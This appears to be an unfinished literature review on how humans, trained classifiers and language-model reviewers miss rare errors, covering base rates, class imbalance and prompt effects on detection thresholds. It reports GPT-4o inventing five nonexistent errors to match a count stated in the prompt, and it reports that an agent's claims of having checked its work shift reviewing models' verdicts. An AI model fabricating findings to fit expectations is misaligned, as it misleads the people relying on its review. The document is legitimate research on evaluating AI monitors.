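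The reversal is less dependable outside such sorting tasks. *Effects of prevalence and feedback in the identification of blast cells* (2025) tested experts and novices on telling cancerous blood cells from normal ones. According to Caruso and colleagues' summary, both groups became stricter about calling a cell cancerous when cancerous cells were rare and they received feedback. Without feedback, neither group's criterion shifted reliably. Expertise may matter too. In *Hip fracture or not* (2023), experts were more ready to report a fracture when fractures were common, while novices were more ready when they were rare.

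A reviewer who looks for vague faults, such as unclear writing or poor style, is more like the people sorting dots. As the bad cases disappear, they may begin to flag passages they used to accept. *'Concept creep' in perceptions of mental illness* found that people's idea of mental illness widened slightly to include milder symptoms as clear symptoms became rarer. A reviewer looking for a definite fault, such as a wrong total, has much less room to redefine it.

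### Attempts to reduce the misses

One remedy is to add targets on purpose so that they are less rare. Chen and Howe describe an earlier luggage experiment that inserted ten bursts of 40 trials into 1,000 trials with a target base rate of 2%. Half the burst trials had targets, and all of them gave feedback. Observers no longer missed more targets in the low-prevalence trials than in the bursts, but they also raised more false alarms, and d′ stayed about the same. In two later studies with other images, d′ increased. The effect of a burst seems to wear off within a few dozen trials.

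Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues spread the extra trials, or probes, through the task. In their first experiment, with 102 participants, 50 scattered probes raised the hit rate about as much as a block of 50 extra trials. Their second experiment tested whether the benefit carries over to other targets. When every probe contained a T, people found more Ts in the real trials but no more Os, and the reverse held when every probe contained an O. In the fourth experiment, the hit rate for the letter that appeared in 80% of the probes rose from 70.5% to 78.9%. For the other letter, it rose from 66.9% to 69.9%, which could be due to chance.

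Probes also helped without feedback, so most of the benefit probably came from the impression that targets were common. False alarms stayed below about 2% throughout, which Becker and colleagues take as a sign that the probes improved discrimination. But with so few false alarms, they could not calculate d′ or the criterion, and a slightly more lenient criterion would be hard to detect. If the results hold outside the laboratory, leaving out null checks on purpose in code given to human reviewers should help them find more missing null checks, but not necessarily more security holes.

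Chen and Howe compared planted targets with double reading, the Australian practice in which two radiologists read each mammogram and a third settles disagreements. In their alternative, only one person read each image first, and readers used the time saved to check extra images that always contained a target, called catch trials. These raised the share of images with a target from 4% to 44% without adding work. Students searched for letters in visual noise in one experiment and for blurred discs resembling tumours in the other.

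Hits probably rose in both experiments. With the more realistic discs, however, false alarms almost tripled, to about 20%, and d′ showed no sign of improving. Chen and Howe therefore advised against a clinical trial. Each experiment had only seven pairs of observers. The two protocols also used different rules to combine readers' verdicts, so the planted targets may not account for all of these changes.

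Another approach is to make people worry about misses. Kunar and colleagues gave untrained participants 500 mammograms, 4% of which contained a cancer. After each block they told one group, falsely, that it was missing about 40% of cancers while most people missed 20%. That group missed far fewer cancers than a group without feedback, but it raised more false alarms and its d′ did not change reliably. Telling people that they were doing better than average had no effect. When the researchers told participants that they were both missing too many cancers and raising too many false alarms, the gain in detected cancers disappeared, and participants still raised more false alarms than without feedback.

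Motivating people gave more encouraging but less consistent results. Signing a pledge to search carefully reduced misses and raised d′ in a letter search, but not in the mammogram task. A text stressing that the work might save lives reduced misses on mammograms without a detectable rise in false alarms. Each group had only 20 people, and each person saw only 20 targets, so these differences need replication. Money can also help. *Graded prioritisation of targets in search* (2023) found that people detected rare targets faster and more accurately when rewards were unequal than when they were equal, though frequency still mattered more than reward.

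### Learning the rate and being told it

In most of these experiments, people learned the base rate from the items they saw. Instructions can also convey it, but they seem to have less influence. In *Self-Generated Expectations of Hazard Prevalence Affect Virtual Search and Rescue* (Tai, Grange and Honey, 2026), 48 students played firefighters who removed explosive cylinders from a virtual building. Each round contained 25 cylinders, and during training an average of either two or six were explosive. Before the test, the researchers truthfully told each student whether the number of explosive cylinders would rise, fall or stay similar.

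Students who trained with six explosive cylinders and were then tested with two removed more harmless cylinders than students who had two all along. They had heard that there would be far fewer to remove, but continued to act as if explosive cylinders were common. When the test also contained six, earlier training made no visible difference. The result concerns false alarms, because students in every group missed few explosive cylinders. Every round contained at least one explosive cylinder, so the study did not directly test the low-prevalence effect. Each group also had only 12 students.

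Instructions have some effect. Tai and colleagues cite work in which a cue that targets would be extremely rare, at about 3%, reduced false alarms and increased misses. In another experiment, people who had started with rare targets searched for longer once the experimenter described targets as common, but still missed many of them. Experience can affect how people search quite quickly, perhaps after as few as ten targets.

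### From pictures to code and documents

Almost all of this evidence comes from people looking at pictures, and it is uncertain how far the numbers apply to reviewing code, proofreading a report or judging a suspicious email. Someone who looks straight at a letter T will usually recognise it, but a reviewer can read every line of a function and still miss the bug, because finding it requires working out what the code does. The closest of these studies to document review is *When experience does not promote expertise* (2021), in which security professionals failed to detect fake identity documents when fakes were rare. However, their task was still to compare faces, and explicit feedback contributed to the misses. It is reasonable to expect some low-prevalence effect in code review, but not to assume that misses would quadruple.

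### Which causes could operate in a detector

Several of the human causes depend on memory of earlier items, because a tightening criterion, a habit of answering "no" and a widening category all develop over a series of judgements. *How one block of trials influences the next* (2022) found that the frequency of skin lesions and the feedback in one block affected decisions in the next, which requires some memory of the earlier images. If an operator calls a detector afresh on each item, the detector has no memory of earlier ones, so none of these changes can develop in it.

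Similarly, a detector's training or prompt could guide it towards some kinds of error and away from others, but its priorities, unlike a person's, would not shift when one kind stopped appearing in the stream.

People also have little reason to give up a search early unless continuing takes time or effort. *Seeing Beyond Salience and Guidance* describes the decision to stop as a balance between the time saved and the risk of missing the target, and notes that it depends largely on how likely people think a target is. A static analyser that applies every rule to every line cannot stop early, but a language model that reasons at length or opens further files before its verdict can. Whatever the base rate in the stream, it could stop too soon if its training favoured short answers or its operator limited its budget.

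## Do trained detectors miss kinds of error they have seldom seen?

The make-up of a classifier's training data affects all its later judgments. If few of the training examples were faulty, the classifier's threshold for flagging an error may be too high, which an operator can correct. It may also have never learned what errors look like, in which case no threshold will help. Most of the evidence comes from classifiers that look for vulnerabilities, which are faults in code that an attacker can exploit.

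### How imbalance raises misses

During training, the classifier gives each example a probability p of being faulty, and an algorithm adjusts the classifier's weights to reduce the average loss. The usual loss is cross-entropy, which is −ln p for a faulty example and −ln(1 − p) for a correct one. This loss is large when the classifier gives the wrong label a high probability.

Suppose that the training data contain 300 correct functions for every faulty one. This is close to the ratio in two of the nine datasets that Guo, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of the Imbalance Issue in Software Vulnerability Detection*, used. If the classifier starts by giving every function a probability of 50%, each function has a loss of 0.69, and the correct ones account for 300/301 of the total. The quickest way to reduce the loss is to lower p for everything. If π is the share of faulty training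 examples and p is the same for every function, the average loss is

−π ln p − (1 − π) ln(1 − p)

If the classifier gives every function the same probability p of being faulty, its average loss is lowest when p equals π, the proportion of functions that are faulty, here about 0.33%. At that point, the loss has fallen from 0.69 to 0.02 and accuracy is 99.7%, but the classifier still cannot tell faulty functions from correct ones.

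With further training, the classifier learns features that raise p for suspicious functions. But p starts at 0.33%, so it exceeds the usual cut-off of 50% only if the evidence is more than 300 times as probable in a faulty function as in a correct one. If errors are more common in the stream than in the training data, or misses are worse than false alarms, the classifier misses errors that it had enough evidence to flag, and a lower cut-off would catch them.

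Having few faulty examples causes a different problem. One of Guo and colleagues' datasets, from the messaging program Pidgin, has 29 vulnerable functions among 8,641. A network with 125 million weights can easily learn something those 29 share by accident, such as a variable name, instead of the missing length check that makes them dangerous. New faulty functions then score no higher than correct ones, so d′ is low. Copying the 29 functions many times gives them more weight in the loss but adds no information about what other faults look like.

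When faulty examples make up a smaller share of a training set, there are usually fewer of them, but not always. A set of a million examples with 1% faulty contains 10,000 faulty examples, far more than the 30 in a set of 60 that is half faulty. To find out whether the share or the number matters, a researcher has to change one and hold the other fixed.

### Rebalancing only the training data

Jiang, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating Large Language Models for Code Vulnerability Detection*, made an early attempt to vary the share of vulnerable functions. They resampled datasets to set this share between 10% and 50%, and fine-tuned open Llama models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. Even 10% is about 30 times the share in the example above.

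Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2025) make the clearest comparison in *Benchmarking Large Language Models for Multi-Language Software Vulnerability Detection*. They collected functions from code changes that fixed publicly recorded vulnerabilities, then trained detectors on fixes made before June 2023 and tested them on later ones. The Python training set had 4,465 vulnerable functions and 71,649 correct ones, a ratio of 1 to 16. They then discarded correct functions until the two groups were equal in size, and trained again. They kept the same number of vulnerable training functions and the same test set, in which 8.8% of functions were vulnerable.

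Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned five language models as classifiers, and the table shows four of them. The fifth, StarCoder-2, flagged almost nothing before rebalancing. The researchers report hit rates and precision, from which the false-alarm rates and d′ can be calculated.

| Model | Hit rate, trained at 1:16 | Hit rate, trained at 1:1 | False alarms, 1:16 | False alarms, 1:1 | d′, 1:16 | d′, 1:1 |
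|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeQwen1.5 | 0.5% | 67% | 0.2% | 49% | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| DeepSeek-Coder | 0.9% | 54% | 0.4% | 35% | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| CodeGemma | 1.4% | 57% | 0.3% | 40% | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| CodeLlama | 0.3% | 79% | 0.2% | 62% | 0.2 | 0.5 |

Rebalancing raised CodeQwen1.5's hit rate, but nearly all of the gain came from a lower threshold for flagging functions as vulnerable. Its criterion fell from about 2.8 to −0.2, and its false-alarm rate rose almost as steeply as its hit rate. Its d′, which measures how well it distinguishes vulnerable functions from safe ones, hardly changed. The rebalanced classifier was still poor, because a flag raised the chance that a function was vulnerable only from 9% to 12%.

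The d′ values for the skewed training set are rough, because each is based on 7 to 28 hits and assumes equally wide score distributions. A better check would be to lower the original classifier's cut-off until its false-alarm rate also reached 49%. If it then caught about 67% of the vulnerable functions, rebalancing would have achieved no more than changing the cut-off.

In Java, where the training ratio was 1 to 10, rebalancing raised hit rates from 3–7% to 33–59%. Average d′ rose slightly, from about 0.7 to 0.85, so these classifiers may also have learned a little more about vulnerable code. In JavaScript, where the ratio was only about 1 to 2, rebalancing removed some 20,000 correct functions and lowered d′ by about 0.2 in four of the five classifiers. Correct examples are useful too, because a classifier learns from them what harmless code looks like.

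The fifth JavaScript classifier, CodeQwen1.5, had a hit rate of 61% before and after retraining, but the retrained version found 134 vulnerable functions that the original had missed and missed 133 that the original had found. Retraining on the same data might also have changed some of these results, so they are weak evidence about the effect of balance. They still show that two detectors with the same miss rate can miss different errors.

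### When the training and test sets both change

*Evaluating Large Language Models for Multilingual Vulnerability Detection at Dual Granularities* (Shu, Fu and colleagues, 2025) compared a balanced dataset with one in which 17% of the functions were vulnerable. The share of vulnerable functions changed in both the training and the test data. The training data kept about 8,100 vulnerable functions, while the number of correct ones rose from about 8,000 to 40,117.

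The hit rate of CodeT5P, a small language model for code, fell from 95% to 29%, and its false-alarm rate fell from 75% to 3%. These changes correspond to a rise in the criterion from about −1.2 to 1.2 and in d′ from 1.0 to 1.3. The result appears to match the one in Python, with a skewed training set raising the threshold and leaving discrimination intact.

However, the two sets also contained different kinds of correct function. In the balanced set, each correct function was the repaired version of a vulnerable one, and a repair may alter only a line or two. To build the skewed set, Shu and colleagues added functions that had not changed between versions of the software. These are probably easier to distinguish from vulnerable code than repaired functions are, which would reduce false alarms and raise d′ whatever the share of vulnerable functions in the training data.

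Models that had no training on either dataset serve as a control, because the training share cannot affect them. Both test sets contain 1,019 vulnerable functions. If these are the same functions, such a model should flag about as many of them in each set when given the same prompt. GPT-3.5-Turbo flagged 62% in both sets, and Llama 3 flagged 50% and 48%. But Code Llama's hit rate fell from 92% to 4%, and DeepSeek-Coder's fell from 18% to 1%. Something other than the training share must have lowered those two rates, perhaps a difference in the vulnerable functions or in how the models were set up, and it could have lowered CodeT5P's hit rate too.

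Shu and colleagues also report the area under the ROC curve, which normally doesn't depend on the threshold. CodeT5P's value rose from 0.60 to 0.63. But both values equal the average of its hit rate and its share of correct passes, which suggests that the researchers calculated them from yes/no verdicts instead of graded scores. An area calculated this way depends on the threshold, so it cannot show whether discrimination changed.

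### A few dozen examples

Guo and colleagues studied much more extreme imbalance, down to one vulnerable function in 306 in their most skewed dataset. They mention one in 500 to illustrate how rare vulnerabilities are in C code by experienced developers, but they did not measure that rate. They fine-tuned two small models from 2020 and 2021, CodeBERT and GraphCodeBERT, on each of the nine datasets. Within each dataset, the training and test sets had the same proportion of vulnerable functions, and most of the proportions belonged to different software projects. The table shows CodeBERT's results on six datasets.

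| Project | Correct functions per faulty one | Faulty functions in the test set | Hit rate | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FFmpeg and QEMU combined | 1.2 | about 1,250 | 32% | 13% |
| LibTIFF | 7.6 | 15 | 53% | 6% |
| FFmpeg | 26 | 33 | 36% | 0.1% |
| VLC | 142 | 7 | 86% | 0% |
| Pidgin | 297 | 5 | 60% | 0% |
| Asterisk | 305 | 9 | 44% | 0.04% |

Guo and colleagues conclude that imbalance leads to poor detection of vulnerable code, and give the 44% for Asterisk as an example. The comparison across projects doesn't support this conclusion. The dataset closest to balance has the lowest hit rate in the table, and one with 142 correct functions for each faulty one has the highest. The counts are also so small that a single function in the VLC test set changes the hit rate by 14 percentage points.

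FFmpeg, a program for handling audio and video, also appears in a separate dataset with roughly equal numbers of vulnerable and correct functions. On that dataset, CodeBERT flagged 62% of the vulnerable functions and 49% of the correct ones, a d′ of about 0.3. On the skewed FFmpeg dataset in the table, its d′ was about 2.7. It missed a larger share of the vulnerable functions there but separated them from correct ones far better, even though it had many fewer vulnerable examples to learn from. Different teams collected and labelled the two datasets, and that evidently mattered more than the ratio of vulnerable to correct functions.

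Comparing remedies within one dataset is more informative. One remedy, mean false error loss, averages the loss over faulty and correct examples separately and adds the two averages, so both groups count equally. With GraphCodeBERT on the skewed FFmpeg data, it raised the hit rate from 52% to 85% and the false-alarm rate from 0.8% to about 9%. The d′ was about 2.4 in both cases, so the original detector already separated faulty from correct code fairly well, and its lower hit rate was due to its threshold.

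Discarding correct functions had the opposite result when there were few faulty ones. Neither model then found any of the vulnerable functions in Asterisk, Pidgin or VLC. Asterisk has only 56 vulnerable functions, so a balanced set can contain at most 112 functions, compared with 8,930 in Zhang and colleagues' balanced Python set. Equal numbers of vulnerable and correct functions should keep the threshold near the middle, so the models probably had too few examples to learn anything useful. This evidence is suggestive at best, because each project had only 5 to 9 vulnerable test functions and the experiments used a single fixed random seed.

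Resetting the threshold also requires labelled errors. Guo and colleagues tried every cut-off from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.01 on a validation set (labelled data set aside for such choices) and used the best one on the test set. CodeBERT then found no vulnerable functions in Asterisk or in the balanced FFmpeg dataset, which has almost 5,000 of them. A handful of faults is too few to choose a cut-off reliably, and steps of 0.01 are coarse when only 0.3% of functions are faulty, but neither problem applies to FFmpeg. Guo and colleagues attribute the failure to differences between the validation and test data. That is hard to accept for a large dataset that they split at random, and a fault in the procedure seems at least as likely.

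### Kinds of error that are rare in training

A detector trained on many errors may still have seen few of a particular kind. Zhang and colleagues sorted the vulnerabilities in their JavaScript test set into 43 types, using a standard catalogue of software weaknesses. CodeQwen1.5, fine-tuned on the original training data, found no vulnerable functions in 30 of these types, and 21 of those 30 each made up less than 1% of the vulnerable training functions. It found more than 60% of the vulnerable functions in seven types, six of which were among the 20 most common in training.

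This looks like the result of the baggage-screening game, in which players missed most of the items that hardly ever appeared. But a type that is rare in training is probably rare in the test set as well. If a type has only one test function and the detector catches 61% of vulnerable functions regardless of type, it has a 39% chance of missing the whole type. Chance cannot easily explain all 30 types, but it makes the link with frequency look stronger than it is. A type with a share just under 1% could also have more than 200 training examples, because the JavaScript training set has 22,198 vulnerable functions. The other nine types that the detector missed completely had larger shares than that.

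Zhang and colleagues also found that CodeGemma, which they prompted without fine-tuning, caught at least one vulnerable function of every type. It caught 94% of the vulnerable functions but also flagged about 88% of the correct ones. A detector that flagged functions at random that often would also catch at least one of almost every type. This is a simpler explanation than the one Zhang and colleagues suggest, which is that language models already know about many kinds of vulnerability and that fine-tuning may alter this knowledge.

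Shu and colleagues' balanced test set allows a fairer comparison, because they report each model's accuracy on the functions linked to each of 25 dangerous weakness types. They split the data at random within each programming language, so types that are common in the test set should also be common in the training set. Seven types have more than 50 test functions each, for a total of 699, and the other 18 types have 420 in total.

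| Detector | Accuracy on the 7 commoner types | Accuracy on the 18 rarer types |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, no fine-tuning | 49% | 51% |
| CodeT5P, fine-tuned | 65% | 55% |
| GPT-4o, fine-tuned | 64% | 57% |
| GPT-4o, fine-tuned, with examples in the prompt | 76% | 76% |

Llama 3 did no better than guessing on either group. The two detectors that relied on what they had learned in training were 7 to 10 points more accurate on the more common types. We would expect this gap if frequency in training helps, though much of it comes from one common type, improper authentication. Accuracy also counts both vulnerabilities caught and safe code correctly passed, so it does not measure how many rare vulnerabilities each detector missed.

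In the last row, a few examples in the prompt seem to remove the disadvantage of rare types, but this may be due to how the examples were chosen. For each test function, Shu and colleagues put the three most similar training functions in the prompt with their labels. Because the data were split at random, the most similar one may often be the repaired version of a vulnerable test function, or the vulnerable version of a repaired one. In either case, it has the opposite label. Without fine-tuning, GPT-3.5-Turbo and DeepSeek-Coder were right only 36% and 39% of the time with such examples, which is worse than guessing and consistent with copying the most similar function's label. GPT-4o may have learned during fine-tuning to give the opposite label, which would work equally well for common and rare types.

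### Rare, or merely harder?

Even if detectors reliably miss kinds of error that were rare in training, the reason may be that those kinds are also harder to detect. In Guo and colleagues' study, CodeBERT missed one overflow vulnerability in Pidgin under several remedies, and the training and validation data contained no vulnerabilities of that type. On LibTIFF, however, the classifier missed functions of five types that were in its training data. With each of three remedies, it still found the same 53% of vulnerable functions as before. Guo and colleagues attribute this to the difficulty of those types, but the classifier may also have had too few examples, since the whole LibTIFF dataset has only 96 vulnerable functions.

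*Cross-Context Review*, which tests language models as reviewers, presents the same problem outside vulnerability detection. Reviewers found about half of the factual errors but fewer than a fifth of the contextual ones. Detection rates by type cannot establish that contextual errors are rarer in the models' training data. Contextual errors may be harder to find however many examples the model has seen, because the reviewer may have to compare a sentence with something else, whereas a wrong date can be visible in a single sentence.

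Which functions are hard to judge also depends on the detector. Shu and colleagues compared the functions that only GPT-4o (fine-tuned, with examples) judged correctly with those that only CodeT5P did. The median length was about 136 tokens (words or pieces of words) for GPT-4o's functions and 96 for CodeT5P's, and GPT-4o's also had more branches. Many test sets leave out the longest functions because small models such as CodeT5P accept only 512 tokens. Jiang and colleagues note that vulnerable code tends to occur in long functions, so hit rates on such test sets may be too optimistic for ordinary code.

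Base rates and difficulty can also change together when the people or models writing the code improve, just as they do when automatic tests remove crude faults before review. Suppose a company's code-writing model produces 80 crude faults and 20 subtle ones in every 1,000 functions, and the detector catches 90% of the crude faults and 30% of the subtle ones, or 78 of the 100. A better model then produces only 8 crude faults and 12 subtle ones per 1,000 functions. The base rate falls from 10% to 2% and the hit rate from 78% to 54%, although the detector still catches the same share of each kind.

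In this example, separate hit rates for crude and subtle faults would show the cause. Separate hit rates are less conclusive for real categories, because the faults within a category can also become subtler. A missing check for an empty value is easy to spot in a five-line function and much harder to spot when the value comes from another file, but both faults count as the same weakness type.

Shu and colleagues provide a small test of whether newer errors are harder to detect. They trained GPT-4o on vulnerabilities recorded up to 2023 and tested it on ones from 2024 and 2025, again with equal numbers of vulnerable and correct functions. Without examples in the prompt, its hit rate was 35%, compared with 46% on the older test set, and its false-alarm rate was slightly lower. The newer vulnerabilities could be subtler or less like the training examples, or some of the older test functions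 could have been in the public code that language models are trained on. With examples in the prompt, the hit rate was higher on the newer functions (75% versus 67%), which counts against their being harder, unless twins again revealed the answers.

A more direct test would remove most training examples of one weakness type, retrain the classifier and run it on the same test functions. Those functions would be no harder than before, so a repeatable fall in d′ for that type would come from its rarity in training. If the classifier missed many of the functions even after training on thousands of examples of the type, a lack of examples would be a poor explanation for those misses.

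## What sets a language model's threshold, and does a stated base rate move it?

A trained classifier's threshold depends partly on the share of faulty examples in its training data, which an operator can usually look up. Operators have no such figure for a language model prompted to review code or documents. How readily it flags errors depends on all of its training and on the wording of its prompt, so operators have to measure its hits and false alarms to determine its threshold.

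Operators can also state in the prompt how common errors are. This may not change the model's threshold, or may move it too little or too much.

### Thresholds when the prompt gives no base rate

In 2024, the strongest language models needed a great deal of evidence before they flagged an error. Kamoi, Das and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating LLMs at Detecting Errors in LLM Responses*, tested 12 models on 900 answers from GPT-4 and Llama 2 70B that experts had checked for errors. Models ranked higher on a public leaderboard had higher precision but lower recall. On GPT-4's answers to a fact-checking task, for example, a later version of GPT-4 flagged only 12% of the faulty answers, with a precision of 95%. Since 63% of those answers were faulty, its false-alarm rate must have been about 1%, which gives a d′ of about 1.1 and a criterion of about 1.7. Llama 2 13B, a much weaker model, flagged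 73% of the faulty answers but also about 76% of the correct ones, so despite its high recall it could not tell them apart.

Between 62% and 81% of the answers in each part of the test set were faulty, so rarity cannot explain the errors that the stronger models missed. A model with such a high threshold misses most errors at any base rate. Someone who first tried it on real data with few errors might wrongly blame the misses on rarity.

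Models from 2025 and 2026 have no common tendency. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) had five of them check restaurant recommendations against a user's requirements and a set of customer reviews. Half of the recommendations broke one requirement, and the reviews always included one that revealed the fault. The models caught almost all of the faulty recommendations, but they also rejected many correct ones: 58% for Alibaba's Qwen3-Next, 53% for MiniMax M2.5, 37% for Google's Gemma 3, and 22% and 26% for two versions of Anthropic's Claude Opus. The prompt stated that the assistant was sometimes wrong, which may have contributed to these high rates.

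Results for proofreading are more mixed. Yang (2026), in *Prompt Framing Distorts Count-Based Evaluation of LLM Error Detection*, asked six models whether passages from essays had errors, without hinting at how many. A human annotator had marked about five errors per passage. On average, GPT-5.4 reported 7.3 more errors than the annotator and Claude Sonnet 4.6 reported 2.9 more, while Claude Haiku 4.5 was close to the annotator's count. Two Gemini models reported 2.1 and 2.8 fewer. Some of the extra errors may be real ones that the annotator did not mark, but such large differences on the same text suggest that the models have very different thresholds.

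Some of these differences may come from post-training, which turns a base model (one that has only learned to continue text) into an assistant. Cacioli compared a base version of Llama 3 with its assistant version on trivia questions. They had almost the same discrimination, but their criteria differed by 0.48. However, this was only one pair of models, and they were again judging their own answers. Laubrock compared six such pairs on judging whether a person or an AI wrote a text. Post-training lowered d′ by 0.34 on average, so it can change discrimination as well as the threshold.

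Small changes in the prompt also matter. Kamoi and colleagues found that listing "error" as the first answer option raised recall by 16 points on average with one wording and by 27 with another. Asking a model to detect errors, instead of asking whether the answer was valid, raised recall by about 17 points. The strongest models changed little. Records of earlier checks in the context can also raise the threshold, according to *Prior Audit-Repair Context Shifts LLM Verifier Thresholds Toward Leniency* (2026). A measured threshold therefore applies only to the model and prompt it was measured with, and an operator who rewrites the prompt has to measure it again.

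### When a trace claims that the work was checked

Traces under review often contain statements such as "I verified the result". Chen and colleagues tested whether such claims make a reviewing model more trusting. They kept the restaurant recommendation and the customer reviews the same and added an account of how the assistant had supposedly reached its choice. The shortest account had four steps. A more detailed one had seven, and in it the assistant claimed to have checked each requirement. In the longest, the assistant also claimed to have re-examined one requirement. For faulty recommendations, this was the requirement the restaurant failed to meet, so the claim was false.

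The accounts made some models reject more correct work, but did not make the models miss more faults. The average false alarm rate across the five models rose from 39% without an account to 60% with the longest one. Qwen3-Next's rate rose from 58% to 96%. The rates for the two Claude models rose by about 10 points, which could be due to chance.

Much of the problem came from how the prompt displayed the evidence. In this version of the task, the customer reviews did not show which restaurant they were about, and about 60% of the explanations for false alarms mentioned this. When the researchers labelled each review with its restaurant, Qwen3-Next's false-alarm rate with the longest account fell from 96% to 65%. But longer accounts still led to more false alarms in the three models from other companies, even with the labels.

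Chen and colleagues conclude that the threshold fell but discrimination did not, because d′ was 2.4 without an account and 2.7 with the detailed one. This conclusion depends on very few verdicts. Without an account, the models missed about 4 of 285 faulty recommendations, and with the detailed one they missed none. If they had missed four again, d′ would have fallen to about 1.9. The rise in false alarms is well established. To be confident that only the threshold moved, we would need a test with harder errors, where the hit rate has room to rise.

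It is also unclear whether the account's length matters or only its claims. Chen and colleagues favour the claims as the explanation, partly because false alarms did not rise further between the seven-step and eight-step accounts. But those two accounts are almost the same length, and every longer account also claimed more checks.

This matters when comparing streams with different base rates. Suppose a company replaces its agent with one that makes fewer errors and writes longer accounts of its checks. The reviewing model's false-alarm rate could then rise as errors become rarer, even though the model has received no information about the base rate.

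### A stated share of 20% or 80%

Laubrock directly tested whether a stated base rate changes a language model's answers, though the task was to identify AI authorship rather than errors. Six open models with 4 to 12 billion parameters, each in a base and a post-trained version, judged whether a person or an AI had written a German text. The texts were short chat messages, newspaper excerpts and summaries of textbook chapters. In the prompt, Laubrock told the models that about 20%, 50% or 80% of the texts in the study were written by AI. The texts stayed the same, so any change in the answers came from the prompt.

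Laubrock measured the model's log-odds, the logarithm of the ratio of its probability for the answer "AI" to its probability for "human". When the stated share of AI texts rises from 20% to 80%, the odds before reading a text rise from 1/4 to 4, a factor of 16. The evidence in the text hasn't changed, so by Bayes' theorem an ideal observer's odds after reading it should also rise by a factor of 16. This adds ln 16, or about 2.77, to the log-odds for every text.

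| | Shift in log-odds from 20% to 80% | Factor by which the odds rise |
|---|---|---|
| Ideal observer | 2.77 | 16 |
| Six base models | 0.18 to 1.40 | 1.2 to 4 |
| Five of the post-trained models | 3.67 to 10.93 | 39 to 56,000 |
| The sixth, OLMo 3 Think | 1.21 | 3.4 |

By this measure, all the base models underused the stated rate, and all but one of the post-trained models overused it. Part of the difference arises because post-trained models give more extreme probabilities in general. Laubrock therefore also measured the shift in standard deviations of the log-odds among texts by the same kind of author. The stated rate moved the base models by 0.9 to 3.3 standard deviations and the post-trained ones by 2.0 to 5.3. The gap is much narrower on this scale, and even some base models responded strongly.

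Laubrock compared yes/no answers under the 20% and 80% prompts in 72 cases, covering every model version, type of text and order of the answer options. The criterion moved in the expected direction, towards answering "AI", in 48 cases, and 42 of these shifts were reliable. In the remaining 24 cases, the model gave nearly all texts the same answer under both prompts, so the criterion had no room to move. The average shift across all 72 cases was 1.19.

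The stated rate had much less effect on discrimination. On average, d′ changed by 0.14, in no consistent direction, although the change was statistically reliable in 28 of the 72 comparisons. An ideal observer's d′ would not change, because shifting every text by the same amount keeps the texts in the same order. Some post-trained models shifted some texts much more than others, which can change the order. In the 14 comparisons where the answers varied enough under both prompts, the criterion changed reliably in all 14 and d′ in only three.

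The response depended on wording that should not have mattered. When the sentence gave the human share first instead of the AI share, the shift for the post-trained version of Gemma 3 4B fell from 10.65 to 5.61. Swapping the order of the two answer options moved the criterion by 0.78 on average, about two-thirds as much as changing the stated share from 20% to 80%. An operator therefore cannot expect a stated percentage to set the threshold precisely.

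These models also did badly on the authorship task. Many of their answers were close to chance, and some models gave human texts higher odds of being AI-written than they gave AI texts. It is sensible to rely mainly on the stated rate when the text provides almost no usable evidence. A model that can see a bug in the code might respond less to a stated rate, or at least change fewer of its verdicts. The lowest rate Laubrock stated was 20%, far above the error rates in many review streams.

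### A stated number of errors

A prompt can also state how many errors a single item contains. For example, the organisers of a 2024 contest on correcting clinical notes used a GPT-4 prompt stating that each note had one error or none. Yang tested the effect of such statements by using five prompts on 123 four-sentence passages, each containing three to seven errors. The first prompt asked whether the text had errors, and the second stated that it did, without giving a number. Of the other three, one gave the correct number of errors, one overstated it by two, and one understated it by two.

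The two false error counts given in the prompts differed by four. The number of errors that the GPT and Claude models reported changed by 3.3 to 3.7 on average between these prompts, or 82% to 94% of that difference. The two Gemini models' counts changed by only 0.1 to 0.2, and they reported too few errors whatever the prompt stated. Saying that the text had errors without giving a number had much less effect. It reliably raised the count only for GPT-5.4 and Claude Haiku 4.5, by about 0.6 errors each.

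A model can invent errors to match a stated number that is too high. In one passage with four errors, GPT-4o found one when the prompt gave no number. When the prompt gave the number as six, it reported the same error and added five that did not exist, including four supposed spaces before punctuation marks. A number that is too low can reduce reports just as strongly. In another passage with four errors, Claude Haiku 4.5 reported 11 when the prompt gave no number and two when the prompt gave the number as two.

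Even telling the models the correct number of errors did little to help them find the right ones. For 83 of the passages, Yang also asked the models for a corrected text and compared their edits with those of two human annotators. Stating the correct number raised an F1 score based only on the number of errors by 0.22 on average, but a score based on the edits rose by just 0.04. A test that gives the expected number in its prompt and then scores the number reported partly measures whether the model repeats what it was told.

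These results don't show how a model would respond to a stated base rate. A prompt that gives the exact number of errors in an item sets a target, and a model may list that many simply to comply, whereas a statement that 2% of functions are faulty sets no target for any one function. Yang's passages also all contained errors, so the study could not measure how often a stated number leads a model to flag clean text.

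### Instructions to check more carefully

An operator can also ask the model to check more closely, instead of stating how common errors are. Alharbi (2026), in *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?*, planted 145 errors in 55 research manuscripts and had two open models review them. With an ordinary review prompt, the models reported 12.1% of the errors. They reported 22.2% when the prompt also told them to check the numbers in the abstract against the results, and the claims about figures against the figures themselves.

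Alharbi did not measure false alarms for this comparison. The models received the verification prompt only for manuscripts with planted errors, and Alharbi scored the reviews only against those errors. The improvement could therefore come from better checking or from a lower threshold. If discrimination stayed the same, the threshold would have to fall by about 0.4 standard deviations to produce this increase in hits, and a false-alarm rate of 2% would then rise to about 5%. The prompt may well have improved the checking too, because it told the models which parts of the manuscript to compare. But without the false-alarm rate on clean manuscripts, we can't tell how much of the gain came from a lower threshold, which would also flag more correct work.

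False alarms have sometimes risen steeply where researchers have measured them, as when GPT-4o had to explain its verdicts on programs. *Calculation and rejection diverge in language models tested at known mechanical limits* (2026) tried to set the threshold by stating the penalty for mistakes. The prompt gave one point for a correct answer to a mechanics problem, deducted nine for a wrong one and gave zero for "cannot solve", so answering raises the expected score only if the model is more than 90% sure. The prompt led models to reject more of the faulty disk problems, but its effect on beam problems varied by model, and Claude Haiku rejected 16 of the 20 valid ones.

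General instructions about caution may barely move the threshold. It hardly changed when Cacioli prompted models to answer more liberally or more conservatively. The conservative prompt made two small models refuse 8% and 11% of the questions and slightly reduced their discrimination.

### What "errors are rare" can be expected to do

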